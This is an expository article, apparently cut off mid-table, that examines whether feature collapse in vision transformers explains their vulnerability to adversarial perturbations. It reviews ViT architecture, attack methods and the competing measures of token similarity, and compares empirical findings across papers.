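# Feature collapse in vision transformers and whether it explains their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations

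## Vision transformers, adversarial perturbations and the claim that connects them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and updates the tokens together through a series of layers. A classifier then labels the whole image. In many deep ViTs, the tokens of an image become more alike from layer to layer, which researchers call feature collapse or oversmoothing. Like older image networks, ViTs often misclassify an image after an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that is chosen to cause an error and is too small for the eye to notice.

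Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) connected feature collapse to adversarial vulnerability in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*. In their account, attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, preserves what tokens have in common and suppresses their differences. Tokens therefore become more alike even on ordinary images, and a perturbation that speeds up this convergence makes the network fail. One might infer that feature collapse is why ViTs are vulnerable at all. That inference depends on several separate claims about how ViTs work and what perturbations do to them, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another.

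The question has some practical importance because many models that take in both images and text use a ViT as their image encoder, so a perturbation that misleads the ViT may mislead the larger model too. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, lists autonomous driving and medical diagnostics among the uses for which good average accuracy is not enough.

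### From pixels to a label

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design for machine translation built around attention. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, and most of what follows describes the resulting model.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches 16 pixels wide, gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. In general, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of width $P$. Each patch in the example holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, three colour values for every pixel. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a patch token, a vector of fixed length. (In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, that length is also 768.) The network places one more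 vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. This token starts out the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch. Over the layers, it gathers the information the classifier needs.

That makes 197 tokens. The network adds a learned position vector to each of them, since attention by itself takes no account of where in the picture a patch came from. Without position vectors, a ViT treats the image as an unordered bag of patches, but in one test by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, removing them only lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 61.4%. Position vectors are also relevant to feature collapse because they make two identical patches of blue sky enter the first layer as different tokens.

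The tokens now pass through a stack of identical-looking blocks, 12 in ViT-Base and 32 in the largest model. If $z_{\ell-1}$ is the table of tokens that enters block $\ell$, with one token to a row, the block computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers inside each token so that all tokens enter the next operation on a comparable scale. MSA is attention and MLP is a small feed-forward network. The terms after the plus signs are the residual connections, which add each operation's input to its output, so that attention and the feed-forward network each compute a correction to the tokens rather than replacing them. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after this addition. The ViT normalises before each operation and does not normalise the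 sum, so the content of a token has an unbroken path from the first block to the last.

Attention works as follows. Three learned linear maps turn every token into a query, a key and a value, and the network stacks these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The entry $A_{ij}$ depends on how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The softmax function makes all entries positive and makes each row add up to one. The output at position $i$ is therefore $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, or in words: **each output is a weighted average of the value vectors of all the tokens.**

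Attention averages the values of tokens, which tends to narrow the differences between them. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 at the first position, and 0.4 and 0.6 at the second, the outputs are 3 and 6, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 3. No choice of weights could have widened it. This is why attention is suspected of causing feature collapse. Vaswani and colleagues named "reduced effective resolution" from averaging as a drawback of their design. Their remedy was to run several attention operations, or heads, side by side (12 in ViT-Base), each with its own queries, keys and values, and to combine the outputs with another learned map. The example also leaves out two parts of the block that can counteract the narrowing. The map that produces the values may enlarge the differences between tokens before they are averaged, and the residual connection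 adds the unaveraged tokens back afterwards.

The feed-forward network consists of two linear maps with a non-linear function between them. It processes each token separately with the same weights, so attention is the only operation in the block that moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network can still make two tokens more or less similar by mapping them to outputs that lie closer together or further apart.

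After the last block, the classifier computes a score for each possible label from the class token alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried using the average of all the patch tokens instead, and this worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate.

### Perturbations that change the label

To say what counts as a small change, one needs a size limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attach to each image $x$ a set of allowed perturbations. The usual choice, and theirs, is that no pixel value may change by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. Gao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 16 on a scale that runs to 255, about 6% of the range. Within the limit, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

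$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$.

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and use it to find which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss most. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the nearest allowed point whenever the total change to a pixel exceeds $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the searches ended at very similar values of the loss. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, and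 PGD has since become a standard benchmark.

A white-box attack uses the model's own weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have those weights but can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, another model that the attacker does have access to, and it often works on the target too. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines transferability as the ability of an adversarial example made for one model to deceive a different one, often of another architecture. The distinction matters for explaining vulnerability because a successful white-box attack may exploit a quirk of one set of weights, whereas a perturbation that transfers must exploit something the two models have in common.

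The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a search for the weights that minimise the loss when the attacker chooses the allowed perturbation that maximises it. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the training images and updates the weights using the perturbed versions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best network was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% accurate against transferred perturbations. The gap roughly indicates how much the attacker gains from knowing the weights.

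Papers usually report attack results as a fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label the perturbation changes. Because this measure counts changed labels rather than errors, an image that the model had already misclassified can add to the total. This makes little difference when, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the models classify nearly all the clean images correctly. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which calls the same measure the fooling ratio, reports fixed perturbations that each changed the label of close to 80% of photographs on several well-known networks. All of these were convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image and have no attention.

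ViTs are no harder to fool than convolutional networks, at least when the attacker has the weights, although some people hoped when ViTs appeared that attention's view of the whole image would make them more robust. Mondal and Jagtap describe one study in which strong white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of ViTs to nearly zero, much as they do for convolutional networks, and another in which convolutional networks matched in size and training did as well as ViTs or better. They also report that perturbations computed on one family do not transfer easily to the other, which suggests that the two rely on different image features even though they are about equally vulnerable.

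### Five premises

The claim that feature collapse explains this vulnerability relies on splitting a layer's tokens into two parts. The mean component is the average of all the tokens, repeated at every position. The token differences are what remains after subtracting the mean component from the tokens. Much of the literature calls these the low-frequency and high-frequency components, by analogy with signal processing. Feature collapse is a state in which the token differences have become small relative to the mean component.

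Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. In trained ViTs, the tokens of the middle and late layers grow alike.
2. Attention causes this, because it keeps the mean component and suppresses the token differences.
3. The evidence for the right answer lies in the token differences, so that losing them does harm.
4. A small perturbation can hasten the loss enough to change the answer.
5. This is why ViTs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations in general.

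The premises depend on one another less than they appear to in the list. Tokens might become similar for reasons other than attention. A perturbation might make tokens similar in a network where they would otherwise have stayed distinct, which would make the fourth premise true and the first false. The first four premises could also all be true even if most successful attacks worked in some other way.

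Gao and colleagues assert the first two premises based on earlier work, which had observed the convergence in deep ViTs and described attention as a low-pass filter, which leaves only the mean component if applied often enough. Their wording varies in a way that matters for a model with 12 blocks. In the abstract, they write that the tokens of the middle and late layers become similar and eventually collapse, while in the introduction they write that tokens "can" do so if the number of layers keeps increasing.

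They are more cautious about harm. They call the diversity of tokens crucial to the performance of ViTs, but the relation they cite is that it correlates with accuracy "to some extent". This is much weaker than the third premise, which is a claim about where in the network the evidence for the answer lies. A result in the original ViT paper is also awkward for the view that diversity is crucial. A classifier that receives the average of the patch tokens, and therefore no differences between them, works about as well as one that uses the class token. If token differences matter, they must matter earlier, while there are still blocks left that can turn them into something the average will preserve.

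Gao and colleagues applied the fourth premise by designing an attack that ignores the label and searches for perturbations that shrink the differences between tokens in the middle layers. The attack changed the answers of the models they attacked and, less often, those of many other models. They measured these changes, but attributing them to the shrinking differences is an interpretation, although a natural one.

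The fifth premise appears nowhere in the paper, which describes feature collapse only as the "inspiration" for the attack. The abstract opens with the need to understand why ViTs are vulnerable and mentions collapse a few lines later, so a reader can easily infer that one causes the other. But an attack that exploits collapse shows only that collapse is one exploitable weakness, not that it explains why other attacks succeed. To support the general claim, one would want evidence that ordinary attacks such as PGD, which target the label and ignore token similarity, also succeed by making tokens more similar. One would also expect ViTs whose tokens stay distinct to be harder to fool than otherwise similar ViTs whose tokens do not. Convolutional networks have no attention, yet they fail about as badly under white-box attack. The two kinds of network may fail for different reasons, but anyone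 who holds that attention makes ViTs vulnerable has to explain why removing it helps so little.

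## What counts as feature collapse, and how it is measured

*Augmented Shortcuts for Vision Transformers* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2021) gave feature collapse its name but used the term for two different things. In the body of the paper, it means that the tokens of different patches become indistinguishable when a ViT's residual connections are removed. In the abstract, it means the continuous loss of feature diversity with depth in mainstream models, which keep those connections.

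The word "alike" is also ambiguous. Two tokens may be equal, point in the same direction, or merely lie on the same line through the origin. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, found all three meanings in the literature and gave a measure for each.

### Equal, parallel or on one line

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of one image at some layer, $X$ the table that holds one token per row, and $\bar x$ their average. If $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $n$ ones, then $\mathbf 1\bar x^\top$ is the mean component and $X - \mathbf 1\bar x^\top$ holds the token differences. The ratio of the two sizes is

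$$\rho(X) = \frac{\|X - \mathbf 1\bar x^\top\|_F}{\|\mathbf 1\bar x^\top\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The ratio is zero only if all tokens are equal. (Dovonon and colleagues write a different matrix norm. The choice affects the value of the ratio but not whether it goes to zero.)

The split comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*. They take one coordinate of the tokens at a time and treat its values across the patches as a signal, which a Fourier transform writes as a sum of waves. The wave of frequency zero is constant, and its height gives the average. All the other waves together make up the token differences and are labelled "high-frequency". This is a coarse notion of frequency because it ignores the order of the tokens.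 The values 1, 2, 3, 4 rise smoothly and the values 1, 4, 2, 3 jump about, but both have a ratio of 0.45. A slow change from one side of the picture to the other therefore counts as "high-frequency" just as much as a checkerboard does.

For tokens that point the same way, the usual measure is the average cosine over all pairs of different tokens,

$$\overline{\cos}(X) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|},$$

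which is 1 if every pair is parallel, 0 if every pair is at right angles, and negative if opposite directions prevail. Cosine ignores length.

The loosest meaning concerns rank, the number of independent directions that the tokens span. Exact rank is of little use for measured numbers, since the smallest deviation from a line adds a direction, and the result depends heavily on the threshold below which one decides to treat a direction as absent. Dovonon and colleagues therefore use the effective rank. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the table, which give the amount of $X$ that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and turns them into shares:

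$$\mathrm{erank}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than the others.

Dovonon and colleagues define oversmoothing in three ways, all based on what happens as the number of layers goes to infinity. A network oversmooths if the ratio goes to 0, the cosine to 1 or the effective rank to 1, depending on the definition. None of the three definitions includes a threshold at which a network with 12 blocks counts as collapsed.

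In the limit, with $n$ fixed, the ratio is the strictest measure, followed by the average cosine and then the effective rank. If the ratio goes to zero, the average cosine goes to 1. Each token is the mean token plus a difference, and no single difference can be larger than the combined size of all the differences, which is $\rho\sqrt n$ times the length of the mean token. The differences therefore vanish relative to the mean token, so all tokens point the same way in the limit. If the average cosine goes to 1, the effective rank also goes to 1. No pair's cosine can exceed 1, so the average can approach 1 only if every pair's cosine does. Nearly all of the table then lies along one direction, though the tokens may still differ in length.

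Neither step works in reverse, and a few pairs of two-dimensional tokens are enough to show it.

| Tokens | Ratio | Cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | infinite (the mean is zero) | −1 | 1 |
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The tokens (1, 0) and (2, 0) are parallel but not equal. The tokens (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have rank one but point in opposite directions, so they are as far from parallel as two tokens can be. Dovonon and colleagues prove that tokens can also converge to multiples of one vector without becoming equal or parallel in a simplified transformer that has a residual connection and uses the same attention weights and value map in every layer. Some tokens then end up opposite to others because the multipliers have mixed signs.

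The table also shows that the order need not hold before the limit is reached. The pair (10, 1) and (10, −1) is closer to collapse than the pair (1, 0) and (2, 0) by the ratio, but further from it by the cosine and the effective rank. Two papers that use different measures could therefore both be right while disagreeing about which of the same two networks collapses more.

Much of the literature treats these distinctions as a matter of vocabulary. Wang and colleagues describe oversmoothing, rank collapse and patch uniformity as manifestations of a single effect. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, prove convergence to a rank-one matrix with identical rows, so what they call rank collapse is the strictest of the three conditions. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, describe the same result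 as tokens becoming perfectly proportional and add that this means perfect uniformity, but the tokens (1, 0) and (2, 0) are proportional without being identical.

### When a shared offset looks like collapse

Two tokens can have a high cosine similarity without losing the information that distinguishes them. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) look nearly collapsed, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a linear classifier can separate them perfectly using only the sign of the second coordinate. A linear map that divides the first coordinate by ten turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The learned maps inside the next block could do the same, whereas no map could separate the tokens if they were equal.

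A cosine near 1 may mean that the differences between tokens have shrunk, or that the mean component has grown while the differences stayed the same. A large mean component still reduces the differences that reach the next operation, because layer normalisation divides each token by a factor that grows with that component. A later map can enlarge them again, unless they have become too small to distinguish from noise or rounding error.

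To remove the offset, it makes more sense to subtract an average token over many images before computing the cosines than to subtract the image's own mean token. The average over many images removes whatever every token of every image has in common and keeps what the tokens of one image share with each other. Subtracting the image's own mean fails because the centred tokens sum to zero. If they also have equal lengths, their average cosine is $-1/(n-1)$ whatever the original tokens were, or about −0.005 for 196 patches.

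### Feature diversity

Instead of dividing the token differences by the mean component, one can simply ask how large they are. Tang and colleagues measure the diversity of a layer as the distance from its tokens to the nearest table whose rows are all the same. Gao and colleagues adopt this with the Frobenius norm:

$$r(X) = \min_z \|X - \mathbf 1 z^\top\|_F .$$

The nearest such table is the mean component. To see why, write each $x_i - z$ as $(x_i - \bar x) + (\bar x - z)$ and expand the squares. The cross terms cancel, because the differences $x_i - \bar x$ sum to zero, and what remains is

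$$\|X - \mathbf 1 z^\top\|_F^2 = \sum_i \|x_i - \bar x\|^2 + n\,\|\bar x - z\|^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on $z$, and it is zero when $z = \bar x$. Feature diversity is therefore $r(X) = \|X - \mathbf 1\bar x^\top\|_F$, the numerator of the ratio $\rho$. Gao and colleagues get the same result by setting a derivative to zero.

The quantity $r$ is the distance to the nearest matrix with identical rows. They describe it as the distance to the nearest rank-one matrix, which is not quite accurate. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (2, 0) form a rank-one matrix, so their distance to the nearest rank-one matrix is zero, but $r$ is 0.71.

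For convenience in their proofs, Tang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues measure distance with the square root of the product of two other matrix norms, the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values. Dong and colleagues note that this composite is not a proper norm because it violates the triangle inequality. Under it, the nearest table with identical rows need not be the mean component. For example, if three tokens of one number each are 0, 0 and 3, the nearest common value is 1.5, but the mean is 1. A proof that the composite distance goes to zero also shows that $r$ goes to zero, because each is at most a constant multiple of the other. However, a bound on one cannot be used unchanged as a bound on the other.

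Feature diversity and cosine respond to different changes in the tokens. Adding the same vector to every token leaves $r$ unchanged but can change the cosine to almost any value. The last three pairs in the table above all have $r = \sqrt 2$, with cosines of −1, 0.98 and 0. Doubling every token doubles $r$ and leaves the cosine unchanged. Both can also rise together, although a higher $r$ suggests growing diversity and a higher cosine suggests collapse. For example, if the tokens (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (20, 2) and (20, −2) some layers later, $r$ doubles and the cosine goes from 0 to 0.98.

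The conflict disappears if all tokens have the same length $s$. In that case

$$r^2 = \sum_i\|x_i\|^2 - n\|\bar x\|^2 = ns^2 - n\|\bar x\|^2 ,$$

and the squared length of the mean token is itself an average of inner products,

$$\|\bar x\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} x_i\cdot x_j = s^2 c ,$$

where $c$ is the mean cosine over all $n^2$ pairs, including each token's pair with itself. Putting the two together gives

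$$r^2 = ns^2(1-c).$$

When token vectors have a fixed length, lowering their diversity is the same as raising their mean cosine. The mean cosine also determines the ratio, through $\rho^2 = (1-c)/c$. Mean cosines of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to ratios of 1, 0.33 and 0.1. Most papers leave out the pairs of a token with itself, which changes the formula for $r^2$ to $r^2 = (n-1)s^2(1-\overline{\cos})$. With 196 patches, the difference is negligible.

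Layer normalisation makes the assumption roughly true. It gives each token's coordinates a mean of zero and a variance of one, so every token has length $\sqrt d$, about 27.7 in ViT-Base. A learned scale and shift for each coordinate then make the lengths vary somewhat. Gao and colleagues compute $r$ just after a layer normalisation, so for them low diversity and high cosine nearly coincide. The two may diverge at the output of a block, where the residual connection has added up unnormalised terms. A value for "token similarity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where in the block it was measured.

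### Tokens that merge into several groups

Suppose the 196 patch tokens of a photograph of a dog on a lawn merge into two orthogonal vectors, with 98 tokens equal to each. Only two distinct tokens remain, but the average cosine similarity between tokens is about 0.5, which hardly suggests feature collapse.

An average cosine of about 0.5 can also arise when all 196 tokens are distinct and every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.5, or when 137 tokens have merged into one and the other 59 are at right angles to it and to each other. The effective rank separates these cases. It is 2 for the two equal groups, about 47 for the one large group with 59 separate tokens, and about 175 when all tokens are distinct. It is therefore worth reporting beside the cosine, even though it is the loosest measure in the limit.

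Masumura and Taki report that in actual transformers, many but not all tokens align into a group with a mutual cosine of 1, which they call partial rank collapse. They plot the whole distribution of pairwise cosines, where a merged group appears as a spike at 1 that an average would hide. Zhang and Papyan (2026) present a relaxed notion of smoothing in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*. They subtract the mean token and count the perpendicular directions needed to account for, say, 99% of the remaining variance. If the tokens have merged into $k$ groups, $k-1$ directions suffice. But a low count doesn't prove that tokens have merged, since tokens spread evenly along a line also need only one direction.

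Such merging is probably best treated as collapse within groups rather than between them. In the example, the features no longer distinguish one patch of grass from another, but they still distinguish grass from dog, which matters more for the label. The argument that feature collapse explains vulnerability is clearest when everything has merged into one group. How much of it applies to partial merging depends on which differences the classifier needs, and none of the measures shows that.

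### Repeated attention and similar layers

Some of the evidence that papers cite for feature collapse concerns something else. Gao and colleagues credit Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepViT*, with observing it, but the main measurement in that paper is of attention. For head $h$ and token $t$, let $a^{p}_{h,t}$ be the column of the attention matrix in layer $p$ that holds the weight of token $t$ in each of the outputs. Zhou and colleagues compute

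$$M^{p,q}_{h,t} = \frac{a^{p}_{h,t}\cdot a^{q}_{h,t}}{\|a^{p}_{h,t}\|\,\|a^{q}_{h,t}\|},$$

which is 1 when the token plays the same part in layers $p$ and $q$. In a ViT with 32 blocks, they found that more than 90% of the attention maps after the 17th block were similar, and they named this attention collapse.

If all tokens are the same, so are all queries and all keys, every attention weight is $1/n$, and the attention matrix is identical in every layer. However, identical attention matrices across layers don't imply that the tokens are the same. If each token attended only to itself in every layer, the matrices would be identical, but attention would not mix the tokens at all.

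In *DeepViT*, Zhou and colleagues also compare the features of the last block with those of each earlier block. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) presents low similarity between the last layer and the intermediate layers as a sign that its method reduces rank collapse. For language models, *StructLens* (2026) writes out the same kind of comparison explicitly, as a sum of cosines between each token at layer $a$ and the same token at layer $b$. Feature collapse, by contrast, concerns the similarity of different tokens at one layer.

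The similarity between tokens within a layer and the similarity between successive layers do not constrain each other. If the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in two successive layers, the similarity between layers is 1 and the similarity between tokens is 0. A block whose corrections are close to zero would produce this result, because the residual connection passes the tokens on unchanged. If both tokens are (1, 0) in one layer and (0, 1) in the next, the tokens have collapsed completely, so the similarity between them is 1, but the similarity between layers is 0.

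Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a more elaborate comparison of layers, has the same limitation. For two layers with tables $X$ and $Y$ of $n$ rows each, one computes the inner products between all pairs of rows, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The centring matrix $C = I - \frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ then removes the mean, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle CKC,\; CLC\rangle}{\|CKC\|_F\,\|CLC\|_F},$$

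where the brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotating nor rescaling a layer's features affects it.

The implications for collapse depend on what the rows represent. If each row represents a different image, CKA compares how two layers arrange the images and contains no information about the tokens within each image. If the rows are the tokens of one image, centring removes exactly the mean component, leaving only the differences between tokens, and the overall size of those differences cancels out. They could shrink a thousandfold from one layer to the next, and CKA would still be 1 if their pattern stayed the same. Gao and colleagues use CKA to choose which layers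 to attack and describe the chosen layers as having relatively high feature diversity, but CKA alone can't support that description.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to one representation can raise the standard estimate of CKA even though no meaningful correspondence exists, and that a debiased version avoids this. The debiased estimate is still biased, however, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They recommend a related distance that has one.

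### Collapse across images

Three other phenomena go by the name of collapse and involve comparisons between images. Neural collapse is a pattern that can appear in trained classifiers: the final features of all images in a class gather around one point, and these points lie at equal distances from each other. Zhang and Papyan provide the cleanest way to separate it from feature collapse. They take the final-layer tokens of many images, with $\mu_i$ for the mean token of image $i$, $\mu_c$ for the mean of its class and $\mu$ for the mean of everything, and split the total variance as

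$$\mathbb E\|x-\mu\|^2 = \mathbb E\|x-\mu_i\|^2 + \mathbb E\|\mu_i-\mu_c\|^2 + \mathbb E\|\mu_c-\mu\|^2 .$$

The terms on the right are the variance within images, between images of the same class, and between classes. The variance within an image is that image's $r^2/n$, so feature collapse makes the first term a small share of the total. If the image means undergo neural collapse, the second term becomes small relative to the third. Either kind of collapse can occur without the other. A network could make all the tokens within each cat photograph equal but give each photograph a different point, or it could spread the tokens widely within each photograph but give every cat photograph the same average. An offset common to all images doesn't affect any of the terms, because each measures differences from a mean. Neural collapse may be beneficial. In Zhang and Papyan's experiments, changes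 that moved networks towards it also raised their accuracy.

In uncertainty estimation, "feature collapse" means that a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs might give a photograph of a lorry almost the same feature vector as a photograph of a dog. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the training data would then miss the lorry. This kind of collapse can happen in a network that represents a whole image as one vector and has no tokens to compare.

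Self-supervised training, which uses no labels, can cause a different kind of collapse, in which the network gives the same output for every image. A common approach trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image, and a constant output trivially meets that goal. The tokens within an image can still differ. For example, the network could ignore the pixels and turn each patch's position vector into a different token, which would give every image the same set of distinct tokens.

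## Do tokens grow alike in trained models?

The first premise of the argument dates from 2021, when Zhou and colleagues tried to improve ViTs by making them deeper. They trained networks with 12, 16, 24 and 32 blocks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Accuracy stopped improving at 24 blocks and fell at 32.

Zhou and colleagues based their explanation, the attention collapse described earlier, on comparisons between layers, not between tokens within a layer. They added that the features stopped changing after the 20th block. Their figure of 90% for similar attention maps is also hard to interpret, because they counted two attention vectors as similar if their cosine exceeded the average among neighbouring blocks, which doesn't show how close to 1 the cosines were. They nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the feature maps "tend to be identical in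 the top layers", and Masumura and Taki later cite the paper as evidence that patch tokens become extremely similar.

Other work from the same year did compare tokens within a layer. Tang and colleagues reported that the patches of an image lose diversity with depth, most severely in networks without residual connections. According to Dovonon and colleagues, *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, by Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), measured similarity by the angle between tokens. They also list *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, by Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), among papers reporting that features grow more similar with depth. But Raghu and colleagues studied the similarity between layers, so only two of these four papers bear directly on the premise.

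### Three measures on the same networks

Dovonon and colleagues computed the ratio of token differences to the mean component, the average cosine and the effective rank at every depth of pretrained models. Four of their models were trained to classify ImageNet. ViT-B and ViT-L follow the original design and have 12 and 24 blocks. DeiT-B and DeiT3-L have the same depths but come from a family with a different training recipe. In all four, the ratio and the average cosine moved towards their collapse values with depth. The effective rank kept dropping in the 24-block models, but in the 12-block models it did not fall consistently and stayed fairly high.

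The rank can stay high while the cosine between tokens rises. In the earlier example, 196 distinct tokens had a cosine of 0.5 between every pair and an effective rank of about 175. Tokens in the 12-block models may have acquired a larger common component while keeping most of their independent directions.

The other two models did not fit the pattern. ViT-Ti, a very small ViT trained on CIFAR-100, moved away from collapse on all three measures. In a BERT-type language model, token similarity alternately rose and fell from layer to layer. Depth alone therefore doesn't make tokens converge, even in networks with the usual attention and residual connections.

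These findings show whether tokens grew more or less alike, but not how similar they became. An average cosine similarity that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and one that rises from 0.5 to 0.95 both move towards collapse, but only in the second case could the tokens be called nearly identical.

### Low averages and merged groups

Zhang and Papyan trained a ViT-B on ImageNet with the DeiT-3 recipe, as a baseline for a modified design, and measured the average cosine similarity between the tokens at the output of each layer. It stayed low at every layer. In the modified versions, trained in the same way, it rose steeply with depth, so the measurement could evidently detect growing similarity. The baseline was not a poor model, since the best of their ImageNet baselines classified about 81% of the test images correctly.

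Masumura and Taki got very different results from ViTs that they trained from scratch on CIFAR. In a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-100, the most common cosine among all pairs of tokens was 1 at every layer they plotted. They found groups of parallel tokens in all four sizes they trained, from Tiny to Large. However, some tokens were outside these groups, and none of the networks reduced an image to a single vector.

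The results may conflict partly because one is reported as an average and the other as a distribution. Suppose half of 196 tokens merge into one vector and the rest are at right angles to it and to each other. Only about a quarter of all pairs then have a cosine of 1, and the average is about 0.25. Zhang and Papyan's low average is therefore consistent with a sizable merged group.

The images may also matter. CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and Masumura and Taki enlarged them to 224, so a patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers little more than two original pixels in each direction. Many neighbouring patches must be nearly the same before they reach the first block. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the peak at 1 disappeared when they trained networks with modified attention on the same enlarged images, though some layers of those networks still had a high average cosine.

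Masumura and Taki's smallest network is harder to reconcile with the ViT-Ti of Dovonon and colleagues. Both are tiny ViTs trained on CIFAR-100, yet the first contains groups of parallel tokens and the second moves away from collapse. Both findings could be true of one network if its tokens started out very similar and most spread apart with depth while some remained merged. Masumura and Taki found a peak in the early layers of their ViT-B as well as the late ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

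### Size, training and the point of measurement

Model size is the most obvious candidate for explaining the remaining disagreement. It probably affects how similar tokens become, but it doesn't determine whether they become similar at all. Under recipes of the same family, Zhang and Papyan's 12-block ViT-B kept a low cosine, while the 24-block DeiT3-L moved towards collapse. The effective rank also fell steadily only in the 24-block models. However, cosines also rose in ViT-B and DeiT-B, which have 12 blocks, and merged groups appeared at every size on CIFAR.

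Stochastic depth, a training technique that skips each block with a fixed probability, explains less. Zhang and Papyan trained models with skipping probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Masumura and Taki used values between 0.1 and 0.3 and still found merged groups. The rest of the training recipe remains a possible cause, but the models also differ in data and size, so comparing the papers can't isolate its effect.

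The class token behaves differently from the patch tokens, and a paper may leave it out of the average. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* compared it with the patches before and after each operation in the block. In DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels, attention made the class token much more similar to the patches, and the layer normalisation before the next attention operation lowered their cosine similarity to zero or below. Even so, the class token hardly affects the average, because it takes part in only 196 of the 19,306 pairs that 197 tokens form, or about 1%. If its cosine similarity with every patch went from 1 to −1, the average would fall by only 0.02.

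Normalisation also changes how similar the patch tokens appear. Dovonon and colleagues recorded the effect of each kind of operation on their three measures. Each cell below gives the change in average cosine, then the change in effective rank.

| Model | Layer normalisation | Attention | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | −0.061; +10.4 | +0.163; −10.2 | +0.005; −10.3 |
| DeiT-B | −0.064; +12.4 | +0.192; −14.3 | −0.052; −8.8 |
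| ViT-L | +0.002; +17.7 | +0.072; −18.7 | −0.058; −17.3 |
| DeiT3-L | −0.166; +19.2 | +0.211; −16.9 | +0.117; −21.1 |
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | +0.006; +0.6 | +0.040; −0.2 | −0.078; +5.2 |

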